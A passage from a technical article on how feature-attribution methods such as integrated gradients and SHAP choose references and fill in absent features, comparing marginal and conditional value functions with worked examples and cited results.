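Choosing Gaussian noise around the input as the distribution leads almost to a method that already existed. SmoothGrad adds noise to an image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages, which gives cleaner-looking pictures. Sturmfels and colleagues derive the connection by writing each reference as $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference from the reference is then $x - x' = -\varepsilon$, and the point a fraction $\alpha$ along the path is

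$$x' + \alpha(x - x') = x + \varepsilon - \alpha\varepsilon = x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon .$$

Putting both into the sampling formula gives the upper line below. The lower line is the variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies the gradient by the input.

$$\hat\phi_i^{\,\text{expected gradients}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl(-\varepsilon_i^j\bigr)\, \frac{\partial f\bigl(x + (1 - \alpha^j)\varepsilon^j\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

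$$\hat\phi_i^{\,\text{SmoothGrad}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl(x_i + \varepsilon_i^j\bigr)\, \frac{\partial f\bigl(x + \varepsilon^j\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

The published derivation omits the minus sign, but this doesn't affect the article's pictures, which show absolute values. SmoothGrad takes the gradient at the noisy copy, where $\alpha = 0$, and multiplies it by that copy. Expected gradients takes the gradient anywhere between the copy and the input, and multiplies it by the noise alone.

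The multiplier makes a large difference to the scores, although Sturmfels and colleagues call the two formulas quite similar. In the product model at (2, 3), the expected-gradients score for $x_1$ is the average of $-\varepsilon_1 \bigl(3 + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon_2\bigr)$, which is 0 because the two noise terms are independent, and the score for $x_2$ is also 0. Completeness requires the scores to sum to 0 because the average output over the noisy copies is 6, the same as the output at the input. SmoothGrad averages $(2 + \varepsilon_1)(3 + \varepsilon_2)$ and gives each feature 6. More generally, when the noise is small, the expected-gradients score is about $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \partial^2 f / \partial x_i^2$, which measures the function's curvature at the input, whereas SmoothGrad reflects its slope.

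Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that the connection may still explain why SmoothGrad's pictures look smooth. Independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so a network could no longer rely on one pixel in a group and ignore the rest, and the scores would spread over the whole group. If they are right, the smoothness comes from assuming that neighbouring pixels vary independently, which is false of real photographs.

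### A reference from an opposing class

Averaged references suit broad questions, but people often have a narrow one, such as why a classifier chose apple rather than orange. Both fruits are round, so a good answer should mention colour and leave out shape. One could attribute the difference between the apple and orange scores. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) explain in *GANMEX* why this does little with a black reference. The orange score stays near zero along the whole path from a black image to a photograph of an apple, so subtracting its attributions changes almost nothing. In their experiments, explanations computed with a black reference were nearly the same whichever class was the alternative.

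They use as the reference the nearest realistic image that the classifier would put in the other class. Formally, for an input $x$ and a target class $t$, they look for the image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_t(\tilde{x}),$$

where $R$ is the probability that the image is realistic and $S_t$ is the classifier's probability for class $t$. To explain why a handwritten 0 is not a 6, the ideal reference keeps the left-hand curve, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. Those strokes then carry the explanation, because everywhere else $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

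A generative adversarial network supplies such images. One network generates pictures while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the generator to make realistic pictures. Shih and colleagues adapt a system that turns images of one class into another and normally trains its own classifier. They replace this classifier with the one they want to explain, keeping its weights frozen, and add a penalty for differences from the original image. Without this penalty, the system could turn a red digit green.

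To measure the result, they used pictures made by pasting objects onto background scenes, and treated each combination of object and scene as a class. When two classes share a scene but differ in the object, the attribution should fall on the object. Their measure divides the average absolute attribution score in the shared region by the average in the region that differs, so a lower value is better.

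| Reference for integrated gradients | Object differs | Scene differs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.711 | 2.440 | 1.591 |
| Random images of the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 | 0.846 |
| Generated image of the target class | 0.459 | 1.027 | 0.747 |

Most of the improvement over a black reference comes from using the right class, and ordinary images of that class already provide it. Even with the generated references, the value is slightly above 1 when the scene differs, so the shared object still gets a little more attribution per pixel than the scene that distinguishes the classes. The measure also gives generated references an advantage, because a reference made to match the input in the shared region forces the scores there towards zero, whatever the classifier does.

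A separate test addresses part of that objection. Shih and colleagues replaced a digit classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Explanations computed against a black reference still showed the digit's shape, even though the classifier no longer worked. With GANMEX, both the generated reference and the explanation changed. Neither changed when the GAN's own discriminator determined class membership instead of the frozen classifier, so the frozen classifier ties the explanation to the model. GANMEX requires a generative network for every classifier, and the quality of its images depends on the number of classes, the number of images per class and the image size. The analyst no longer has to choose a reference colour but must choose the opposing class, the distance measure and the weight of each penalty.

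Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, use a method that requires less computation for microscope slides of tissue. These slides are so large that software cuts them into patches and turns each patch into a list of features. For a slide with a tumour, the reference consists of patches drawn at random from 30 slides of the opposite class. Vu and colleagues reject a vector of zeros because it may carry an unintended meaning for these features, and the dataset mean because it is biased towards the most common class.

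They also change the quantity that the scores divide up. In place of one class score they use the squared distance between the model's raw class scores (its logits) at a point on the path and at the reference, so that completeness reads

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \bigl\lVert f_{\text{logit}}(x) - f_{\text{logit}}(x') \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Because the formula squares the change from the reference, it gives the same value to a patch that lowers the tumour score by 2 as to one that raises it by 2. It therefore does not distinguish evidence against the diagnosis from support for it.

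To evaluate attributions, Vu and colleagues start from patches of the opposite class, insert the slide's own patches in order of their scores, and record how soon the model reaches the correct diagnosis. On lymph-node slides with breast cancer, and with a widely used slide classifier, their method scored 0.950, where 1 is best, compared with 0.893 for the plain gradient and 0.891 for both integrated gradients and expected gradients. On one type of lung cancer the lead was larger, at 0.603 against 0.396 for integrated gradients. With a simpler classifier, the lead on the breast cancer slides was smaller, at 0.965 against 0.962.

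These results are weak evidence about the opposite-class reference, because all the path methods in the comparison used it. The gain comes from the squared distance. Integrated gradients with this reference did no better than the plain gradient, which has no explicit reference. The evaluation also begins from opposite-class patches, so the method and the test use the same idea of absence.

### A reference on the decision boundary

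When a bank uses a model's score to approve or decline applicants, the score at which the decision changes is a natural point of comparison. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call this score the neutrality value and choose a reference input that produces it. The attributions then divide the difference between an applicant's score and the neutrality value among the input features.

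Many inputs lie exactly on the approval threshold, and the choice of baseline among them can determine whether a feature appears to help or hurt. Suppose the lender in the loan model approves ratings of 12 or more, and an applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 4 has a rating of 14. Two possible baselines have a rating of exactly 12. Against an income of 4 and savings of 4, the applicant's income scores 2 and savings 0. Against an income of 5.5 and savings of 1, income scores −1 and savings 3.

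Izzo and colleagues therefore add a rule that treats the features evenly. For a single-layer model, the reference sets every feature with a positive weight to the same percentile $p$ of its distribution, and every feature with a negative weight to percentile $1 - p$. The output rises with $p$, so searching upward from $p = 0$ finds the point where the output reaches the bar. If 5.5 and 1 are both at the 70th percentile of their distributions, the rule selects the second of the two borderline applicants above. The rule is reasonable, but the decision does not require it.

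Neutral references are harder to find for deeper networks. Izzo and colleagues rewrite the network as many single-layer pieces and work backwards from the output, finding a neutral point for each piece. A network with two hidden layers of ten units ends up with 100 references, each feeding a different copy of a first-layer unit. The scores are then no longer based on a comparison with a single borderline applicant, so the idea loses much of its appeal. The computation needed for the search also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

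Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and on credit card default records with 23 features. As they replaced the most important features with their reference values, only the neutral reference brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero. It was bound to reach zero, because replacing every feature gives an output of 0.5, where the classifier has no preference. They also removed the top features from the data, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. Averaging over the data did best on the synthetic sets, and the neutral reference did best on the credit data. They conclude that the two rank features about equally well. The advantage of the neutral reference is therefore that its scores are easy to interpret for a given decision, and this holds only where there is a threshold.

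Reference values can also be learned, as in *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), which finds one for each feature by minimising a loss function. The loss function therefore determines what it means for a feature to be absent. On an income dataset, an existing method's reference values gave a large positive score to a capital gain of zero in a prediction that somebody earns over $50,000, which makes no sense. On a decision tree built so that the correct Shapley values were known, the learned values gave more accurate scores than the other reference values tested.

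### A reference defined by the prediction

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the reference as a prediction instead of an input. This prediction gives every class the same probability, which is 0.001 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. It represents a model with no preference, and its definition is the same for photographs, text or heart recordings.

Gradients still have to be taken at actual inputs, so FRInGe starts at the photograph and changes it step by step until the prediction is as even as possible. It computes the route in the space of predictions. The square roots of a set of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares add up to 1. The shortest route between two predictions follows a great circle on this sphere. With two classes, the midpoint between a prediction of 90% and 10% and an even split is about 72% and 28%.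 FRInGe places waypoints along the route and at each one searches for a small change to the image that brings the prediction closer to the next. It limits the size of the steps and penalizes rough textures. It then adds up the gradients along the resulting series of images to get the scores.

The penalties are essential. When Martino and Tschiatschek followed the waypoints by the simplest route, without the penalties, the prediction became much more even, but the image hardly changed visibly and the explanation was speckled. This problem led Sundararajan and colleagues to require more of a reference than a near-zero output. Countless images produce an undecided prediction, including imperceptibly altered copies of the original. The preference for smooth images, which is an assumption about images rather than predictions, determines which of them the method finds.

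The method often stops short of its target. Without the cap on step length, ResNet-50's final prediction still had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.4 from the even split, where 0 is a perfect match and 6.9 is complete certainty. The cap makes the sums more accurate but usually leaves the prediction further from the target. Even with the cap, the scores for ResNet-50 missed completeness by an average of 42% of the change in output, compared with 1% for the smaller ResNet-18.

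Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on photographs, using six networks. FRInGe did best on five of the networks in a test of whether the size of the scores matches the change in the model's confidence as pixels are added. In tests of only the ranking of the scores, a method that moves from a blurred image to a sharp one did better, possibly because the tests also blurred the image to hide pixels. FRInGe took between 4.7 and 22.3 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps. On ResNet-152, the slowest network, it took more than five minutes per photograph on a powerful graphics processor.

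Martino and Tschiatschek say that the predictive reference is a design choice. An even split suits the question of why the model has any preference. They suggest a tie between two classes as an alternative for explaining why the model chose one over the other.

### Changing the path

Some researchers keep the reference and attribute noisy explanations to the straight path between it and the input. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found that, along the path from a black image to a photograph, the output often hardly changed from one step to the next while the gradients were still large. Most of the gradient therefore pointed away from the direction of the path. These off-path components should cancel over the whole path, but they are similar from step to step, so pixels that don't affect the output receive scores.

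Guided integrated gradients uses the model's gradients to determine its path. At each step, it moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest gradients, where an unfinished pixel is one that has not yet reached its final value. It leaves pixels with large gradients until later, because their gradients may have fallen by then. The user can also force the path to cross the straight line at fixed points, called anchors, to limit how far it goes into images unlike any the model has seen. The method still satisfies completeness, but each step depends on the one before, so the steps of one explanation can't be computed in parallel, as they can with a straight line.

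In the product model with the reference (0, 1), the straight line to (2, 3) gives $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of 2. At the reference, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so the guided route moves $x_2$ to 3 first. The output stays at 0 because $x_1$ is still 0. Then $x_1$ moves and receives the full score of 6. The rule keeps out noise by moving features while they have little effect, but here it also gives a score of 0 to $x_2$, which the output depends on.

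Kim and colleagues fix in advance the order in which their path from the reference to the photograph adds detail. They break down the difference between the two by singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The path adds the strongest patterns first, usually the broad shapes, and the weakest last, usually fine texture and noise. One decomposition per colour channel is enough, and an explanation took 1.21 seconds, against 1.05 for integrated gradients. The method still needs a reference, which Kim and colleagues list among its limitations.

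### Does a better path make the reference matter less?

Kim and colleagues tested this with DiffID, a measure that Yang and colleagues introduced. DiffID is the result of an insertion game minus the result of a deletion game. In the insertion game, software adds pixels to an emptied image from the highest-scored down and tracks the model's confidence in the class. A good explanation makes confidence rise early, so the average confidence is high. In the deletion game, software removes pixels from the full image in the same order, and a good explanation makes confidence collapse early. For integrated gradients on ResNet-18, Kim and colleagues report 0.256 − 0.097 = 0.159.

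Half-empty images are out-of-distribution inputs, so a model's confidence may change because the images are unusual as well as because pixels are missing. The subtraction is meant to remove the first effect. Both games use such images, so the effect cancels to the extent that it shifts confidence equally in both.

Kim and colleagues then varied the reference for three path methods, on 500 ImageNet photographs and the same network. Higher values are better.

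| Method | Black (zero) | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Replacing the black reference with a blurred copy of the input nearly doubles the result for plain integrated gradients. The result for the spectral method varies less than a quarter as much. Kim and colleagues conclude that their path is robust to the choice of reference.

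The table also shows that the benefit of the path depends on the reference. The spectral path is ahead of the straight line by 0.189 with a black reference, but by only 0.010 with a blurred copy. Somebody who uses integrated gradients could therefore get most of the improvement by changing only the reference. With the mean colour, the guided path does slightly better than the spectral one. Kim and colleagues' main comparison, on three datasets, gives integrated gradients a black reference, which is where it does worst in this table.

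Explanations can also differ when DiffID is steady, because the measure condenses a whole map of scores into one number, and two quite different maps can get the same number. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that solve physical equations, provides an example from outside image classification. In a model of flow through porous rock, a reference of zero makes the rock impermeable wherever a value is absent, which may be physically implausible. Using the average permeability of the sample avoids this. The two references gave about the same results for faithfulness to the model, but *OperatorSHAP* warns that explanations with different references answer different questions and need not be correlated. It recommends reporting the reference along with the scores.

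The spectral path has its own setting, which controls how much the arrival of strong patterns overlaps with that of weak ones. At the highest setting, the path becomes the straight line again. Kim and colleagues recommend 0.4. On photographs of pets, raising it to 0.6 lowered DiffID from 0.521 to 0.363, slightly below the 0.379 of plain integrated gradients. This change was much larger than any that the three references made on ImageNet. The recommended order also depends on the kind of data. In a pilot study on text, where the strongest patterns do not correspond to broad shapes, the spectral method came close to integrated gradients only when the overlap was large.

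## How SHAP fills in absent features

Unlike integrated gradients, SHAP switches features on one at a time, so it mostly runs the model on inputs that combine some of the original values with substitutes for the absent features. The value function determines where the substitutes come from.

### Three value functions

Let $x_S$ be the input's values for the present features, and let $\bar S$ be the set of absent features. The literature mostly uses three value functions:

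$$v_{\text{single}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[ f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) \bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \bigr]$$

The single-reference version is the rule already applied to the loan model, with $x'$ as the reference input. The marginal version draws many rows from the background data $D$ without regard to the present features, copies the absent values from each row, and averages the model's output. The conditional version averages the output only over cases that match the input on every present feature, so it uses any information the present features give about the absent ones. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

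The loan model's score is 2 × income + savings, and the average applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 1. Suppose applicants with an income of 5 have average savings of 2, and applicants with savings of 4 have an average income of 5.5. Here are the values and scores for the applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 4.

| Features present | Single reference (4, 1) | Marginal | Conditional |
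|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Income | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Savings | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Both | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Score for income | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Score for savings | 3 | 3 | 4 |

When only the savings of 4 are known, the conditional version fills in an expected income of 5.5, which gives a rating of 2 × 5.5 + 4 = 15. The actual income is lower, so adding it reduces the rating to 14. Income raises the rating by 3 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second, so its score is the average, 1.

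The single-reference and marginal columns agree because the loan model is linear and the reference is the average applicant. In other models they can differ, and the marginal version itself has variants. These variants give different scores for the product model $x_1 x_2$ when half the background rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the average output is ½ if one draws whole rows, but ¼ if one draws each feature separately, because separate draws also produce (0, 1) and (1, 0). The scores for the input (1, 1) therefore add up to ½ with whole rows and ¾ with separate draws.

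When the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree, because the present features carry no information about the absent ones. Features in real data are rarely independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed independence to make it easier to compute, so in practice KernelSHAP computes marginal scores. Researchers disagree about whether this approximation is an error or an improvement on the definition.

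### A feature that the model never uses

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of why it matters how absent features are filled in. The model returns its first feature, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the two features are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output for the input (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is ½, so the attributions to the two features must sum to ½.

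| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Score for $x_1$ | ½ | ¼ |
| Score for $x_2$ | 0 | ¼ |

The two versions give different values only when $x_2$ is present alone. In the marginal version, $x_1$ is still 0 half the time, so the output averages ½. In the conditional version, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the output is 1. Each feature in the conditional version therefore adds ½ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so $x_2$ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

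A different model shows a problem with the marginal version. The function $11x_1 - 10x_2$ has the same output as $x_1$ on these data, because the two features are always equal. Its conditional scores are again ¼ and ¼. Its marginal scores are 5.5 and −5, because the calculation also runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data and where the outputs are 11 and −10. Conditional scores thus depend on correlations in the data as well as on the model, while marginal scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs that may not exist.

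### The case for marginal scores

Sundararajan and Najmi object to crediting an unused feature because they want the scores to describe the model. The Shapley value's Dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that changes nothing. The conditional version satisfies this axiom for the value function $v$ but not for the model $f$. In the example, $v$ rises when $x_2$ is added to the empty set, even though $f$ ignores $x_2$. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could see a positive score and wrongly conclude that it does.

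They found the same thing in a linear model of diabetes progression fitted to data from 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features. The conditional scores still gave credit to the other seven, while the single-reference scores gave them zero.

A conditional score can move in the opposite direction from the output. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $100x + y$, and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. When $y$ rises from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1, the output rises from 100 to 101, but the score for $y$ falls from about 16 to about −8. The score is higher at $y = 0$ because $y = 0$ implies $x = 1$ in these data, and $x = 1$ adds 100 to the output.

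Conditional scores also need other examples that match the input, and there may be none. With continuous measurements, often no training example shares any of the input's exact values. The input then matches only itself, and every feature gets the same score whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tried accepting near matches, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the scores changed with the tolerance, and they saw no clear way to set it.

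Janzing and colleagues defend marginal scores with the theory of causation, which separates observing a value from setting it. A low barometer reading makes rain more likely, but pushing the needle down does not. Researchers write $do(X = x)$ for setting a value by hand. A model's inputs cause its output, so Janzing and colleagues ask what happens to the output when someone sets the present features and leaves the others alone:

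$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument needs no assumptions about causes in the outside world, because it separates a person's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. For example, entering a different income into the loan model does not change the savings entered.

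This separation also suggests a reply to the complaint about unrealistic inputs, which is that a program's output is a fact about the program even when no real person has that combination of numbers. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge, however, that replacing features one by one is likely to create less realistic inputs than the straight path of integrated gradients, such as images that mix black pixels with pixels from the photograph.

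### The case for conditional scores

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, answer that such facts about the program are uninformative. Training shapes a model's behaviour on inputs like the training data, but its behaviour on other inputs is largely arbitrary. Marginal scores depend on the model's behaviour on those other inputs, so they are not a controlled study of how it uses its features.

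Frye and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the data, 1% of the cases were outliers, whose first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its first five features the five highest scores. The marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional scores failed far less often.

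Marginal mixtures did badly in this test because they combine readings of 0 with readings of 1, and that combination is what makes a case an outlier. The calculation therefore created its own outliers. This makes the test hard for marginal scores, and the failure rates may not carry over to models with other tasks.

Frye and colleagues defend giving credit to unused features on the grounds that a model can depend on a feature's information without using the feature itself. They trained a network on census data to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000, then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people and were equally accurate. In the retrained network, the average marginal score for sex was zero, while the conditional scores were similar for both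 networks. The zero correctly shows that the retrained network no longer responds to the sex entry, but an auditor could easily take it to mean that the predictions no longer vary with sex, when they had hardly changed.

The practical difficulty is to estimate how the absent features are distributed given the present ones, for every subset of features. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended KernelSHAP to do this. One of their methods gives each background row $x^k$ a weight that depends on its distance $d_k$ from the input, measured on the present features only:

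$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f(x_S, x^k_{\bar S})}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\left(-\frac{d_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

When $\sigma$ is small, only close matches get much weight, and there may be few of them. As $\sigma$ grows, the weights even out and the result approaches the marginal version. The method worked well when few features were present, so the combined version by Aas and colleagues uses it for up to three features and assumes a multivariate normal distribution for larger subsets.

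They applied the combined version to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk most according to the conditional scores and lowered it most according to KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the correct scores for this customer, so the case shows how much the choice of method can matter but not which explanation is better.

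Frye and colleagues estimate the conditional value function directly by training a second network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. On survey data about drug use, with ten yes-or-no features, they could calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436, by counting exact matches. The second network's error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for marginal mixtures. A generative model that filled in the absent features had an error of 0.0536, about halfway between the marginal error and the lowest possible error. Two analysts who both choose conditional scores can therefore get different explanations if they estimate the distribution differently. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies networks pretrained on other tables of data to the same estimation problem.

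Both sides have published experiments in which their own scores are more accurate, but these experiments often use that side's definition of the correct score. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and defined the correct score as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the marginal score. Aas and colleagues counted the exact conditional score as correct. In their simulation with ten skewed and dependent features, the average error was 1.182 for KernelSHAP and 0.199 for their best conditional method. Such results show how well software estimates a chosen quantity, but not which quantity to choose. The outlier test is stronger evidence because its standard of correctness comes from how Frye and colleagues generated the data, independently of either value function.

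### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the question. Marginal scores suit questions about a particular model, and conditional scores suit questions about the part of the world the data describe.

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change that such a replacement produces. The score is still useful to a declined applicant who wants to know what would change the lender's decision.

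A biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug response is asking about the data. Chen and colleagues took the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes that the lasso had dropped. Crediting genes the model doesn't use is an advantage here because several models with different genes might fit the data equally well.

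The same study gives a good reason not to change the value function. Marginal scores from an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, recovered the genes about as well as the conditional scores did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours. People with a question about the data may therefore do better to train a different model than to change the value function.

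Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation beyond those the model uses. Chen and colleagues used health data from 25,535 people to build a mortality model with age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but without body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the explanation, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important, although the model had not changed. Adding an excluded feature in this way can reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for it, though Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can too.

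Even when a model is highly accurate, the choice between the two questions still matters. Higgs and colleagues studied a network that explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data from the Lorenz-63 system. Its attributions could still depart most from the physical equations where its forecasts were best. Attribution scores can therefore describe such an accurate network correctly and still be a poor guide to the physics.

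The two versions can also be used together. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) develops a decomposition that unifies them. In the duplicate-feature example, a reader who saw both scores for $x_2$, 0 and ¼, could tell that the model does not use $x_2$ and that the ¼ comes entirely from its correlation with $x_1$.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the debate ongoing. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional scores, holds that a model's output on implausible combinations of features has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also adopts conditional scores, arguing that the alternatives put too much weight on the model's algebraic form. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard.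 However, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) observe in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that people commonly implement the single-reference and marginal versions because these are simple to estimate.

### Which population to compare with

Every version except the single reference also requires a population. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a driver will crash. One can compare a driver with everybody who holds a licence or only with similar drivers. Suppose the predicted risk for an 18-year-old is 9%, and the average is 4% over all drivers and 8% over 18-year-olds. Against all drivers, the scores add up to 5 percentage points, and age may well account for most of them. Against other 18-year-olds, they add up to 1 point, and age scores zero because everybody in the background data has the same age. The choice of population therefore determines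 whether the scores explain why this driver is riskier than drivers in general or riskier than others of the same age.

A subgroup background and the conditional version both use similar people, but the subgroup stays fixed throughout the calculation, while the conditional version starts with the whole population and narrows it as each feature is added. The conditional scores therefore still add up to the difference between the prediction and the population's average prediction.

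Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using the zero scores deliberately. For a declined loan applicant, the reference input can match the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. All the credit then goes to features the applicant can change, such as whether they have a high school diploma. This makes the explanation more useful to the applicant, but it would be misleading in an audit for age discrimination, because age would score zero even if the model relied heavily on it.

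*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Noorchenarboo and Grolinger, 2025) also changed the population, explaining unusual electricity readings by comparing them with training examples from similar contexts instead of randomly chosen ones. Its similarity measure gives more weight to the features that matter most to the model. Across five datasets, this approach reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average.

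Some of that variability comes from random sampling, but the new background also changes what the scores explain. They explain why a reading differs from typical consumption if the background examples are random, and why it differs from consumption in comparable circumstances if the examples are similar to the reading. If the anomaly occurred on a hot afternoon and the background consists of hot afternoons, temperature will get little credit. That helps an engineer looking for a faulty device, but not one who wants to know how weather affects demand. The lower variability does not show which comparison is better, since a background of one fixed example would have no sampling variation.

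Whoever picks the background can therefore influence which features appear to matter.

### How much the scores can change

People generally expect a tiny change in the input or the model to have little effect on the explanation. Lin and colleagues derived limits on this effect, which depend on how the method removes features. They assume that the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two inputs, and that its absolute value never exceeds $B$, which is 1 for a classifier's probabilities. The value function then changes by at most the following amount per unit of distance.

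| Rule for absent features | Limit for a change in the input | What matters for a change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference | $L$ | Largest difference between the two models on any input |
| Marginal | $L$ | Largest difference between the two models on any input |
| Conditional | $L + 2BM$ | Largest difference on inputs that can occur in the data |

The conditional version has an extra term because a change in a present feature has two effects. It changes the model's input directly, and it also changes which values of the absent features are likely. The constant $M$ limits how fast that distribution can change. Formally, for any set of present features,

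$$d_{TV}\bigl( p(X_{\bar S} \mid x_S),\; p(X_{\bar S} \mid x^*_S) \bigr) \le M\, \lVert x_S - x^*_S \rVert ,$$

where $x^*$ is the changed input and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues show that the condition holds with

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2} \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})},$$

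where the $\lambda$ terms are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For two standardised features with a positive correlation $\rho$, this comes to $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$. It is 0 for independent features, about 0.6 for a correlation of 0.5 and about 5 for a correlation of 0.99. At 0.99, a classifier's limit is thus about $L + 10$. If one continuous feature is an exact copy of another, no finite $M$ exists and the guarantee disappears. A Shapley value averages differences between two values of $v$, so it can change by at most twice the limit for $v$.

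Conditional scores have a stronger guarantee than marginal scores when the model changes. The functions $x_1$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2$ agree on every input that occurs in the duplicate-feature data, so their conditional scores must be identical. Their outputs differ by 10 on the input (1, 0), which never occurs, and this makes the large gap between their marginal scores possible. Frye and colleagues' two census networks show the same weakness of marginal scores. The networks gave the same prediction for almost everyone but had very different marginal scores for sex.

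These limits describe the worst case, and typical changes may be much smaller. The main analysis also assumes that software can calculate each value function exactly, which is a strong assumption for the conditional version because the estimated distribution adds errors. A smaller $L$ tightens the limit on input changes for all three rules, and in their experiments Lin and colleagues made attributions more robust by making the model's output vary more smoothly.

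## Absent words and image patches

Replacing an applicant's income with another applicant's from the background data usually still gives a believable loan application. Words and image patches are harder to replace. The third word of one sentence rarely makes sense as the third word of another, and a patch of sky pasted over a dog's nose is still recognizable as sky. Most methods for text and images therefore try to leave the position empty. How a model handles the gap depends on its architecture and training.

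### Blacked-out patches

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so it needs a complete grid of pixels, and any removed pixels must be replaced with other values. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Its attention layers can combine any number of tokens, so one can remove a patch by leaving out its token, and the remaining tokens keep their positions.

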